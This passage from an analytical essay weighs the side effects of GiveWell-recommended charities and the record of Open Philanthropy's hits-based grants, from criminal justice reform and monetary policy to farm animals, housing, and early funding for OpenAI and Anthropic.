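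The programme's rules barred anyone under 18. Borrowers had to sign or thumbprint a statement that the migrant was an adult, staff checked identity cards, and the software would not accept a younger applicant. Evidence Action's leaders believe that the teenagers did not receive loans directly. The teenagers may have left home independently of the programme, or an adult in the household may have taken the loan and passed on the money. The investigators Evidence Action hired described the safeguards as robust, but they had no documents or interviews from the local partner that made the loans.

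GiveWell saw no good reason to think that the programme systematically raised the risk of such accidents. That is hard to reconcile with the programme's purpose, which was to persuade people who would otherwise have stayed at home to travel for work. Anyone who migrates takes on the risks of the journey and the workplace. If an evaluator credits the loans with a share of the migrants' wages, it should also count the same share of the migrants' accidents against the loans.

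The trial results allow a rough estimate of that share. In 2014 the offer of money raised the proportion of households sending a migrant from 34% to 77%, so 43 of every 77 migrant households, or 56%, sent someone because of the offer. On that basis, the offer caused 2.8 of the five deaths. In the 2017 trial researchers found no effect on migration, which would mean that the offer caused no deaths and brought no benefit. The 2.8 is probably too high for these deaths, because teenagers may not have responded to the loans as adults did, and people who stay at home have accidents too.

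### Riots, poached health workers and theft

Wenar asks American readers to imagine that Chinese trillionaires have paid for a pill that lengthens children's lives, and that teachers hand it out without asking parents. One child comes home vomiting and another is too faint to walk. He based the story on events in Tanzania, where parents rioted over a mass deworming campaign.

The riots took place in Morogoro in 2008, before the effective altruism movement existed, so its money did not cause them. Parents rushed to the schools after hearing that children had died from the deworming pills, and many pupils began to faint or vomit once the rumour reached them. Wenar is right that MacAskill later promoted this kind of programme. The deworming programmes that GiveWell went on to fund could cause similar harm, but organisers can avoid most of it by talking to the parents first.

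Development economists worry more about charities hiring health workers away from government jobs. Wenar cites a study in rural Uganda showing that infant mortality can rise when this happens. Charity workers improved care in villages that had no government health worker. In villages that already had one, the charity often recruited that person, who then did less government work, and more infants died. GiveWell's top charities mostly work through government staff or pay patients, so they are less likely to leave a clinic without staff, but they can still draw staff away from other duties. New Incentives began paying stipends to government clinic workers as part of its 2024 changes, and a nurse who earns extra for vaccinations may spend less time on other work.

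Theft did more damage to GiveDirectly. In 2022 some of its staff in the Democratic Republic of the Congo stole about $900,000 meant for poor families. GiveDirectly disclosed the theft and apologised. Families who had planned around the promised money were left worse off than if nobody had promised them anything. The sum was a small fraction of what GiveDirectly gave out that year, but nobody traced what the thieves did with it, and the province had many armed groups. In 2019, after two earlier frauds by GiveDirectly staff, GiveWell had written that controls strict enough to stop all wrongdoing would cost most charities more than they were worth, which is probably true for small thefts.

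### The neighbours of people who receive cash

Researchers have carefully measured one possible harm of giving cash to some households in a village, which is that the others may face higher prices with no extra income. An early study of GiveDirectly in Kenya gave some support to this worry, because neighbours who received nothing seemed to spend less than similar households in villages without transfers. GiveWell at one stage took 5% off the value of GiveDirectly's transfers for such losses, but it made no similar deduction for the cash New Incentives hands out.

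Dennis Egger, Edward Miguel and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment, published in 2022. GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in an area of 653 villages in western Kenya. The researchers randomly chose whether two-thirds or one-third of the villages in each cluster would receive transfers, and which villages those would be. They could therefore compare recipients with non-recipients in the same village, and untreated villages near many recipients with untreated villages near few.

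The transfers were worth over 15% of the area's yearly output, which could have raised prices noticeably, but prices rose by only about 0.1% on average. Shops and mills had spare capacity, so much of the extra spending increased sales instead of prices. Households that received nothing were spending about 13% more a year and a half later, mostly because they earned more from work. Each dollar given raised local output by about $2.50. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly, but random assignment and the size of the study limit how much this could have influenced the results.

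The findings from Kenya may not apply in every country. In the Philippines, a government cash programme raised the price of eggs and other fresh foods in remote villages, and more children in families that did not qualify were stunted. Whether cash transfers help or harm neighbours depends on how easily traders can bring in more goods.

GiveWell sharply raised its estimate of GiveDirectly's work in 2024, partly because it counted a good side effect, the gains to neighbours. In *Leif Wenar's The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter said that many of the side effects missing from GiveWell's figures are good and that most are comparatively small. The Kenyan study supports the first claim, but nobody can know whether effects that no one has measured are small.

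### How many deaths would change a ranking?

A simple sum shows how large the missing harms would have to be. Suppose a programme costs C dollars for each death it averts, and causes h deaths for every 100 it averts. Its true cost per life saved is then

C ÷ (1 − h/100)

A programme that costs $4,500 per death averted and causes 10 deaths per 100 really costs $5,000. For one programme to fall level with a second that costs D dollars, h has to reach 100 × (1 − C/D). GiveWell's September 2025 list gives these results:

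| Programme | Compared with | Deaths caused per 100 averted that would make them equal |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A, $3,500 | Malaria medicine, $4,000 | 12.5 |
| Malaria medicine, $4,000 | Vaccination incentives, $4,500 | 11 |
| Vaccination incentives, $4,500 | Nets, $5,500 | 18 |
| Nets, $5,500 | Saving a life in a rich country, $1 million | more than 99 |

For vaccination incentives, 18 per 100 would mean that the first $16.8 million caused about 1,400 deaths, whereas the essay reports two. This calculation assumes that nets cause no deaths, and any they did cause would raise the figure.

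Smaller side effects could change a funding decision when a programme only just qualifies. In March 2025, GiveWell recommended $19.1 million for New Incentives to cover nine states until March 2028. It rated the programme at between 11 and 44 times its benchmark, depending on the state, and its funding bar was 8 times. Side effects would have to cancel 27% of the programme's benefit to bring it down to the bar in the weakest state, and 82% in the strongest.

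Rare events such as robberies or truck accidents cannot produce numbers like these. A side effect would need to be nearly as common as the benefit, as it might be if a programme drew health workers away from hundreds of clinics, or if a government spent less on health because donors were spending more. Widespread effects like these deserve most of the research, because Wenar's most vivid examples are the least likely to change where money should go.

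GiveWell's counterfactual adjustments partly account for the effect on governments, but they only reduce the benefit credited to a programme. They do not capture the harm if foreign money leads a health ministry to do less for years afterwards, or if a charity displaces a state service and then leaves. Fewer children received vitamin A capsules after Helen Keller Intl's quick exit from two Nigerian states, which shows that this can happen.

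### The replies

GiveWell answered on the Effective Altruism Forum that its research takes potential downsides into account, that most if not all of the information in the essay is on its own website, and that some of what WIRED published was misleading or inaccurate. Wenar did find most of his evidence in GiveWell's published pages, and few charities would have made it so easy to find. But GiveWell reported the killings in a subsection of its review and left them out of the estimate, so a donor who used only the estimate would not have learned about them.

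The philosopher Richard Chappell replied at more length in *Moral Misdirection*. He argues that a writer can mislead readers with true statements alone, by drawing their attention to small truths and away from larger ones. He compares this to reporting every real death from vaccination without mentioning how many more people die unvaccinated. He thinks Wenar did the same to aid. Most readers of the essay already have reasons not to give, he argues, and some will now keep their money, so more children will die of malaria. He therefore rejects the demand that GiveWell put a count of deaths on its front page, which he likens to printing a skull and crossbones on syringes.

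He makes a related objection to Wenar's "dearest test", in which people facing a big decision look at someone they love and say that they would go ahead even if that person were among those hurt. Under the test, donors don't have to picture the same person as the child who dies because they did nothing. After Wenar published a follow-up, *Open Letter to Young EAs*, another reader on the forum defended the exercise as a way to bring people back from abstractions, but agreed that it should treat acting and not acting alike. With that change, the test would favour giving in most of the cases Wenar describes.

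Chappell is right about the danger, and the numbers above show that Wenar's essay did little to help readers judge the scale of the harm. But Chappell's argument doesn't justify leaving the two deaths out of the spreadsheet. A line that read "7,900 deaths averted, 2 known deaths caused" would put the harm in proportion and frighten few donors. The comparison with vaccines also supports part of Wenar's case. Health authorities can tell people that the risk is tiny because they collect reports of suspected side effects, investigate them and publish what they find. GiveWell lists possible harms, as a vaccine leaflet does, but has no system for collecting reports of suspected ones.

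Wenar mocked MacAskill for writing about aid and a 50% rise in sub-Saharan life expectancy in a way that implied aid had caused the rise. Wenar was right that no expert would credit aid with the whole rise, but as John Q points out, that does not show that aid contributed nothing. John Q defended aid as a whole with a deliberately modest estimate. Even if all aid since the end of colonial rule, nearly $1 trillion, had added just one year to African life expectancy and achieved nothing else, that would be at least a billion years of life at about $1,000 each. Rich countries commonly pay $50,000 to $100,000 for one more year.

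Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, found two claims in the essay. The first is that the recommended charities have bad effects as well as good ones, and the second is that nobody can be sure which effects they will have, so evaluators sometimes have to withdraw their endorsements. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, reports that Pettigrew acknowledges some of the harms but denies that either claim is a reason to abandon the approach. Both claims support a demand for openness, which GiveWell could easily meet by adding a line to its model, but neither shows that a donor should stop buying nets. Pettigrew adds that if people gave only where they had personal ties, they would abandon those in the greatest need, because most of the world's wealth is far from most of its poverty.

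Schliesser thinks Pettigrew missed Wenar's best point, which is that long-distance giving predictably benefits people who make careers in aid and predictably distorts incentives and power where the money is spent. Schliesser also notes that outside charity was not a main cause of South Korea's escape from poverty. He doubts that the thought experiment about a child drowning in a pond can help anyone think about laws, trade and institutions. He is willing to assume that GiveWell does more good than harm, so he mainly criticises what the movement neglects.

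If the harms of bed nets are counted, the harms of Wenar's own proposals should be too. In earlier work he argued that rich countries should stop buying oil and other resources from dictatorships. Chris Armstrong, a political theorist, commented under Schliesser's post that Wenar does not engage with the large body of research on what happens to the poor when trade with their country stops. Schliesser agreed that, judged by its consequences, the proposal was not very helpful.

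Wenar asks whether GiveWell will let poor people whom its grants may have harmed file a grievance. This is the essay's most practical demand, but it has received little attention. A telephone line in local languages, run by someone other than the charity, would give robbed caregivers and angry parents a way to complain. It would also produce the figures on harm that GiveWell lacks. The chlorine programme showed that a charity's own monitoring can be badly wrong even when it is counting successes, and charities have less reason to look for people they have hurt.

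## How did the grants that no trial could test turn out?

Wenar's examples mostly concern side effects of programmes whose main benefit someone had measured. Much of the movement's money has gone to work that nobody can measure in that way, such as campaigns to change a law or research that may take decades to produce any benefit. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has been the largest funder of this work. Holden Karnofsky, who then approved its grants with Cari Tuna, explained the reasoning in an April 2016 essay, "Hits-based Giving".

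### Why fund projects that will probably fail?

Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He suspected that the best philanthropy resembles venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for everything else. At an Open Philanthropy (2017) event in New York, he described ten big bets, nine of which "fail miserably and even comically".

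Karnofsky's evidence came from history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the farm research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, an heiress and feminist, paid for the early research that led to the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky conceded in a footnote that such stories may mislead, because nobody tells the stories of failed projects. But he argued that few philanthropists have been that prominent, so he had not picked his examples from a huge number of attempts.

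To make such bets, Open Philanthropy gave up several rules that GiveWell follows. It would not insist on strong evidence, defer to experts or avoid controversy. It also did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing, because that requirement might lead staff to avoid good projects that were hard to explain. Staff argued for a grant in an internal paper, and colleagues wrote the public version once the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. In each field, Open Philanthropy hoped to leave most decisions to the person who knew the subject best. Karnofsky still required staff to seek out the best arguments against a grant, consider how much damage it could do, and be open about their doubts.

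The internal papers meet half of the first test, since the funder wrote down its reasons before paying. But outsiders usually saw those reasons only after the decision, when their objections could no longer affect it.

### What could count against the method?

A funder that expects nine grants in ten to fail learns almost nothing from one failure. If each grant has an independent 10% chance of success, ten in a row will fail about 35% of the time. Thirty in a row will fail about 4% of the time, so a long run without a success is real evidence against the funder's judgement. In practice the chances are not independent, because a change in public mood can make every grant in a field fail at once.

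The successes also have to be large. GiveWell estimates that nets save a life for $5,500. A funder whose grants succeed one time in ten has to save lives for about $550 each in the successful ones to match the nets. It can count only the part of a success that would not have happened without its money. The 2016 forum post *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* raises the concern that without good selection the approach becomes "random giving", which would do only as much good as the average project in the field. The average project may be worse than nets.

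A third kind of evidence, which doesn't depend on luck, is whether a funder continues to fund a programme that falls below its standard by its own estimate. A funder that does so is not following its own method, whatever the grants later achieve.

The current version of the essay, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is more cautious than the original. It predicts that some grants will have no impact, many will do about as well as expected, and a few will account for a disproportionate share of the good. Coefficient Giving says it will not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. It also suspects its models are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic.

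### Criminal justice reform in the United States

About two million people are in American prisons and jails. Open Philanthropy believed that governments could lock up far fewer people while making communities safer, and in 2015 it hired Chloe Cockburn to lead the work. It described the decision as largely a "bet on Chloe".

Where possible, the team assessed each grant with a formula that valued a year of prison avoided at $50,000 and a year of jail avoided at $100,000. The team wanted benefits worth at least 100 times the cost, so a $1 million grant had to prevent at least 2,000 years of prison, after discounts for uncertainty and for other groups' contributions.

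Open Philanthropy gave more than $200 million to criminal justice reform in over 390 grants between 2015 and 2021, according to its *Criminal Justice Reform* page. In November 2021 it closed the programme and moved the team to a new organisation, Just Impact. The total includes the programme's last and largest grant, the seed money for Just Impact, which Open Philanthropy's grant list records as $52.9 million.

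Open Philanthropy's reason for leaving criminal justice dates from 2019. Until then, it had wanted each dollar to do as much good as giving $100 to someone on a typical American income. It raised that standard to about $1,000 because GiveWell was finding more good programmes than expected. In a 2020 interview, Cockburn said that Open Philanthropy's own estimates put its criminal justice grants at about $250 per dollar, well above the old standard but only a quarter of the new one. She thought the true value was closer to $1,000, partly because avoiding a year of jail might be worth $250,000, and partly because the politics of the moment were unusually favourable.

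Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, calculated that Open Philanthropy gave about $100 million of the money after the 2019 rethink. Large grants followed within months, including $10 million to the Alliance for Safety and Justice and $7.8 million to the Justice Collaborative. Sempere, who works on forecasting, first thought these were farewell gifts, but then noticed that other programmes had also spent more that year.

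He also built a model of what the money could have achieved. With round numbers from inside his ranges, it works like this:

- There are 2 million prisoners, and reform frees half of them.
- Each year in prison is as bad as losing two years of healthy life.
- The campaign brings the reform forward by 20 years, has a 4% chance of success, and deserves 75% of the credit.
- Multiplying these together gives 1.2 million years of healthy life.
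- At a cost of $8 billion, each year of healthy life costs about $6,700.

Sempere ran the same kind of calculation for a small, well-chosen campaign to close Rikers, a notorious New York jail, and for two of GiveWell's recommendations at the time.

| Use of the money | Cost per year of healthy life | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Reforming the whole US system | $8,160 | $1,300 to $290,000 |
| Closing Rikers | $837 | $200 to $19,000 |
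| Cash transfers (GiveDirectly) | $690 | $160 to $2,700 |
| Bed nets (Against Malaria Foundation) | $245 | $90 to $800 |

His first version put system-wide reform at $76,000 per year of healthy life. Within days, readers found that he had mistakenly averaged the cost per year across possible outcomes. Suppose a $1 million grant has an equal chance of buying 10 years of healthy life or 1,000. The cost per year is then either $100,000 or $1,000, which averages $50,500. But a funder who makes two such grants and gets one of each result has bought 1,010 years for $2 million, or about $1,980 a year. After the correction, the gap between prison reform and bed nets fell from several hundredfold to about 33-fold, and closing Rikers looked nearly as good as cash transfers.

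Sempere's ranges are his own guesses. He left out the money saved on prisons, the wages of people who would be free to work, and any change in crime. He also names his unfamiliarity with the research as a main weakness. His model implies that reform costs roughly $13,000 for each year of prison avoided, while Cockburn's figure of 250 implies about $200. The estimates are so far apart that counting the prison years actually avoided would show which was closer.

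Open Philanthropy's *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* contains no such count. In it, the funder credits the team with influencing the field's priorities, attracting other major donors and contributing to "some notable wins", which it does not list. The notice also does not mention any effect on crime, although safer communities were part of the original case.

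One hope for Just Impact was that it would raise money from other donors. According to *With More Donors on Board, Open Philanthropy Is Spinning Its Criminal Justice* (2021), five other donors committed $39 million at the start. If the work did a quarter as much good per dollar as GiveWell's, $50 million of seed money would break even only if it attracted another $150 million that would otherwise have done no good.

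Sempere asked why an organisation that compares causes so carefully had chosen criminal justice reform. Open Philanthropy's staff told him the truest explanations were early calculations, the value of learning about the field and the hope of influencing other donors. Several outsiders suspected the reason was the funders' progressive politics, or a wish to seem less strange for funding causes such as AI. Sempere could not decide between these accounts. The staff's explanation fits the 2015 decision well, since calculations at the time favoured the programme, but it fits the spending after 2019 much less well. Charities do need time to adjust when a large donor leaves, but Open Philanthropy would probably not have agreed in 2015 to spend as much on leaving the field as it spent working in it.

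### Campaigns for looser monetary policy

Central banks cool an economy by raising interest rates, which holds down prices but reduces employment. Open Philanthropy thought that the US Federal Reserve worried too much about inflation and too little about unemployment, especially after the 2008 financial crisis. A small change in Fed policy could affect millions of workers, and few donors were interested. According to Open Philanthropy's *Macroeconomic Stabilization Policy* page, it made 39 grants worth over $26 million in this area, working on US policy from 2014 to 2021 and then turning to Europe.

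One recipient was Fed Up, a campaign for lower interest rates and more public involvement in the Federal Reserve, run by the left-wing Center for Popular Democracy. In 2018, when unemployment was low, Open Philanthropy made a $100,000 grant for the campaign. It wrote that it had become "less confident" about the right short-term policy but still thought the campaign worth supporting, according to the grant text copied on Longterm Wiki's *Center for Popular Democracy Action Fund* page. Another recipient was Employ America, a research and advocacy group for full employment, whose founder, Sam Bell, had been a consultant to both Open Philanthropy and Fed Up.

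During the pandemic the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to almost zero and Congress spent trillions of dollars. In a 2021 interview Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said that policymakers had moved in his grantees' direction and that the grants might have played a small role. He called this "a big win". By early 2022, US inflation was close to 8%.

*Critique of OpenPhil's macroeconomic policy advocacy*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that spring, accepts that looser policy did good for most of the decade and criticizes only the 2021 grants. It argues that by then extra stimulus was creating few jobs and a great deal of inflation, and that real average wages had fallen. It also warns that higher US interest rates would pull capital out of poor countries and that angry voters would turn to populists. Its most telling point is that Open Philanthropy can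 claim a big win only if the advocacy changed policy, in which case it also shares the blame for the inflation.

It is less clear whether anyone could have foreseen the inflation. In May 2021, forecasters in one private survey gave only a 0.5% chance that inflation would exceed 4% that year. The same month, Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, publicly warned of it, and an econometric paper estimated a 32% chance of inflation above 6% in 2022. The critic admitted endorsing the programme as late as August 2021. Open Philanthropy had itself written that its grantees might keep asking for low rates after this stopped being helpful. According to the critic, groups it funded argued against higher rates until early 2022.

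The critic's fears came only partly true. The Democrats lost the House of Representatives in 2022 and the presidency in 2024, but prices were only one reason, and grants of this size can have had only a tiny effect on prices. Inflation fell to about 3% in 2023 while unemployment stayed below 4%, so reducing inflation led to fewer job losses than many economists had expected.

The programme was also weak on expertise. In his essay, Karnofsky had made deep understanding of a field one of the conditions for taking big risks, but nobody at Open Philanthropy worked full-time on this one. He told the journalist Ezra Klein, in an interview that a reader quoted under the post, that the funder had backed the experts whose position seemed to come from caring about everyone equally, rather than setting out to master the subject and correct the Federal Reserve. Other readers pointed out that an economist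 who fears inflation may care about everyone equally too. If the disagreement was really about how the economy works, the funder could not tell which experts were right by judging their values.

The Open Philanthropy official in charge of the grants replied that more jobs in a slump have to be weighed against more inflation in a boom. He was reconsidering the area and planned to write about it later. Open Philanthropy eventually stopped its US work in the area. It called its final $1.25 million for Employ America an "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of costs. The programme page still cites the pandemic recession as proof of what a strong response can do, and does not discuss the inflation that followed.

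### Gene-drive mosquitoes

A gene normally has a 50% chance of passing from parent to offspring. A gene drive is an engineered stretch of DNA that passes to nearly all offspring, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the insects that carry it. Target Malaria, an international research project that Open Philanthropy has funded, hopes to use gene drives to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria. If this worked, nobody would need to keep buying nets or persuading families to sleep under them.

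Such a grant is the clearest example of a hits-based bet. Suppose a donor gives $20 million, and success would save 200,000 lives that nothing else would have saved. The same money spent on nets would save about 3,600 people, at $5,500 a life. The grant only has to raise the chance of success by 1.8 percentage points to do as much good.

In 2025 the government of Burkina Faso, one of the countries where Target Malaria worked, ordered it to stop. The project had released engineered mosquitoes there, but none with a gene drive. The halt doesn't show that the technology fails, but it does show that success in the laboratory is not enough, because mosquitoes cross borders and a single unwilling government can block a release. Estimates of the chance of success will be too high if they consider only the science or assume that governments will agree because the benefits are large.

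Coefficient Giving lists gene drives among its bets that have not succeeded so far, writing that the money has advanced the science but "hasn't yet saved lives". This is candid, but the bet can't be judged a success or a failure, because the funder does not say when it would expect the work to save lives or what result would make it stop.

The same funder had more success with a less daring malaria project when it supported late-stage trials of the R21 vaccine, which health services are now giving to children in Africa. Coefficient Giving counts this among its biggest wins, although Berger says that Katharine Collins, who helped invent the vaccine as a graduate student and later joined his staff, deserves much more of the credit than the funding.

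### Farm animals

When Open Philanthropy began funding work on farm animals in 2016, the largest groups in the field had budgets of a few million dollars each, and most tried to change what people eat. One popular method was handing out leaflets about factory farms. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities much as GiveWell recommends health charities, published early estimates of how much good a leaflet did, but later withdrew them because the underlying studies were too weak to support them. Such studies have to rely on people's own reports of their diets, and people who have just read about suffering chickens have a reason to understate how much meat they eat.

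Open Philanthropy funded campaigns by groups such as the Humane League and Mercy for Animals, which pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. It hired Lewis Bollard to run the programme in 2015, despite publicly worrying that he was too inexperienced, as he was only a couple of years out of law school. Coefficient Giving says that within a few years the campaigns had won cage-free commitments from more than 2,700 companies, improving the lives of over 250 million birds a year. In its March 2026 letter, it says its work has improved the lives of more than 3 billion farm animals, and it projects another 10 billion over the next decade if the reforms last.

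Pledges are easier to check than diets, but a company that has made one may not have kept it. One of Open Philanthropy's forecasts for a grantee referred to commitments that would help more than 20 million hens "if implemented". Coefficient Giving publishes the number of companies that have made promises, but not the share that have kept them. Its totals also include animals helped by changes other than cage-free reforms. Even if the cage-free rate of 250 million birds a year had applied for all ten years since 2016, it would come to 2.5 billion, so at least half a billion of the animals counted must have benefited from something else. The projection of a billion animals a year is four times the cage-free rate.

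It's also hard to say how much better off each animal is. A hen without a cage still lives in a crowded shed, but the totals count her the same as an animal whose life has changed completely. Some companies might have switched anyway as customers grew uneasy about cages. Even so, these campaigns are the most convincing success among the areas covered here. They had a visible target and quick results. The field also had very little money before Open Philanthropy arrived, so another funder would probably not have paid for them.

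The most serious criticism of the programme is about its effect on the movement it funded. In *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023), a collection of essays, activists and scholars argue that effective altruists' money narrowed animal advocacy. They say donors favoured corporate campaigns with countable results, while groups whose work is harder to count, such as sanctuaries and local vegan organisers, lost out. The complaint is strongest where a group changed its plans to win a grant, and weaker where the money was new, because a sanctuary loses nothing when another charity gets a donation the sanctuary would never have received.

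In his 2026 letter, Berger partly concedes the danger, warning his staff against believing that a funder has all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". The risk is high in a small field where one funder leaves most decisions to one programme officer, as Karnofsky's essay recommended. Outsiders could test the charge by comparing the neglected groups' budgets before and after 2016.

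### Housing reform

Coefficient Giving's favourite domestic success is the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, or YIMBY, which wants cities to allow more homes. Many academics already believed that zoning rules made housing expensive, but hardly anyone was organising to change them. Berger, who then ran the US policy work, made small grants to two Californian groups and to the first YIMBY conference. These were enough to make Open Philanthropy the movement's biggest funder. Coefficient Giving now claims two wins for its grantees: New York's "City of Yes", which it calls the city's largest zoning reform in 60 years, and California's SB 79, a 2025 law allowing denser building.

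Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, lists housing reform among the movement's achievements, alongside the lives GiveWell has saved. Her source is the funder's own announcement, so she adds no independent evidence. Coefficient Giving expects the two reforms to "enable hundreds of thousands of new housing units", but developers have yet to build most of them, and the funder says in the letter that most of the work lies ahead. Rents were rising steeply in both states, and voters might have demanded change even without the early grants.

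Even a successful grant has to do a great deal of good to meet the funder's standard. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) sets that standard at 1,000, down from about 2,000, which means that a dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone earning $50,000 a year. If the reforms lead to 200,000 extra homes, each worth $50,000 to a household on that income, the total benefit is $10 billion. If the grants deserve a tenth of the credit, their $1 billion share justifies spending up to $1 million. The standard of 100 that applied when Berger made the first grants would have justified up to $10 million. The housing grants may well pass, since the early ones were small and the gains may spread to the wider economy, but the announcement of a new law isn't enough to show that they do.

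Coefficient Giving also chose which successes to claim and which failures to admit. Besides the gene drives, the failures it lists include its post-Covid campaign for pandemic preparedness spending, most of which the authorities never approved, and science projects that stalled or changed little. It doesn't say how much any of these cost, so outsiders can't tell whether the successes have made up for them.

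### How good are the funder's forecasts?

Open Philanthropy collected one kind of evidence that could count against it. Staff who recommended a grant could add predictions with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a charity would have employees in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), written by a staff member, reviews these predictions. Staff had made 2,850 of them by March 2022, about one for every $1 million granted. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had judged 743 of those true or false.

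On the whole, the stated probabilities were about right. Events that staff thought 60% likely happened roughly 60% of the time. The exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence, which came true only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of these. The overall score was 0.217, better than the 0.30 or so for GiveWell's forecasts about New Incentives. It breaks down into three parts:

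0.250 − 0.037 + 0.004 = 0.217

The 0.250 is the score for always answering 50%. Open Philanthropy's staff reduced it by 0.037, out of a possible 0.25, by telling likely events from unlikely ones. The 0.004 is the penalty for probabilities that were too high or too low. The staff therefore judged their own uncertainty well, but were not much better than chance at predicting which grants would reach their goals. Prieto reports that they made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. Untrained volunteers in a well-known forecasting tournament scored about 0.21, although on different questions.

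He also lists reasons to discount the result. The person who made a prediction usually judged whether it had come true. Another 487 predictions had come due but had not been scored, often because staff waited until a grant was up for renewal, and these may differ from the scored ones. Only 13% of all the predictions looked four or more years ahead, and four years is a short time for a bet on changing the law or eliminating a disease.

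The larger gap is in the choice of questions. Staff predicted whether a charity would hire two analysts, whether they would want to renew a grant, or whether an expert would think well of the work. Sempere pointed out that these forecasts concentrated on single grants and did not cover whether Open Philanthropy would come to regret entering a field. In 2017 nobody seems to have estimated the probability that it would leave criminal justice within four years. Sempere proposed offering prizes for criticism that changed a decision and letting outsiders bet real money against the funder's plans.

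Other checks have also been partial. Of the 660 grant forecasts GiveWell made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had results when it gathered them. GiveWell found their score reasonable but thought it still had a lot of work to do to make the exercise useful. Coefficient Giving closed its fund for forecasting research in March 2026, though it still asks its staff to make predictions.

A more revealing test came when GiveWell and Coefficient Giving rated each other's grants. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that they agreed closely on GiveWell's grants, which Coefficient Giving rated 1.11 times as highly as GiveWell did. Coefficient Giving rated its own grants 1.27 times as highly as GiveWell did in a 2022 sample and about 3 times as highly in a 2025 sample. Different researchers looked at different grants in the two samples, so the rise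 may not be a trend. Much of the disagreement was over guesses that no trial can check, such as how often a campaign for a new law succeeds and how long its effects last.

Coefficient Giving gave equal weight to both sides and now converts between their figures with a factor of 1.6, up from 1.18. It admitted that it was probably "mildly biased" in favour of its own work. The change made GiveWell's programmes look better by comparison and helped them get more money. In the same post, Coefficient Giving wrote that some of its other fields offer fewer signals strong enough to change a decision, which makes it harder to learn from failed grants there.

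## Did grants for AI safety reduce the danger or add to it?

AI safety is work meant to stop advanced AI from causing disasters, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Open Philanthropy began funding it in the mid-2010s. Critics say that some of the money increased the danger by helping to build the companies now racing to develop the technology. If they are right, these grants were worse than a failed campaign for prison reform, which mostly wastes its budget.

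### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI, a small non-profit laboratory founded in 2015, approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader grant. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million over three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work. Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no shares. It wrote in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership more than on anything the money would buy.

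Open Philanthropy thought that organisations building very powerful AI would influence the outcome far more than groups that only studied the risks. It thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be "extraordinarily important" if such AI arrived within 20 years. It also expected that working closely with OpenAI would raise the standing of safety research in the field and improve safety researchers' careers. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Open Philanthropy admitted that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as broadly as possible, and said it would not be surprised by further disagreements.

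In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum was too small to matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been gaining something else, the approval of a leading funder of AI safety. On that view, the grant could have sped up OpenAI's work even if the money made no difference, because approval helps a laboratory recruit.

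Open Philanthropy wrote down in advance how it would judge the grant. It would ask whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI research groups, whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did, and how far OpenAI's leaders agreed with it about the risks. OpenAI is still one of the leading groups, but Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published an answer about whether the partnership changed anything. When a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum raised that question, Moskovitz replied that he was unsure what could legally be shared. He said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time and energy on safety and governance.

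Karnofsky left the board in 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined it the same year. On 17 November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board. A law firm that OpenAI hired later concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of product safety or the pace of development. This finding makes it hard to present the dismissal as an attempt to stop a dangerous product. Altman's return also raises doubts about what Open Philanthropy bought with its 2017 grant, since it only ever had one seat, and even four of the six directors could not enforce their decision against the staff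 and the main investor.

### Early money for Anthropic

In 2017, Dario Amodei was an OpenAI researcher, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky's future brother-in-law. He and his sister Daniela left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in early 2021. Anthropic (2021) announced a first funding round of $124 million that May. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, led the round, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round, which Anthropic put at $580 million, including $500 million from FTX. Unlike the OpenAI grant, these were investments made in exchange for shares.

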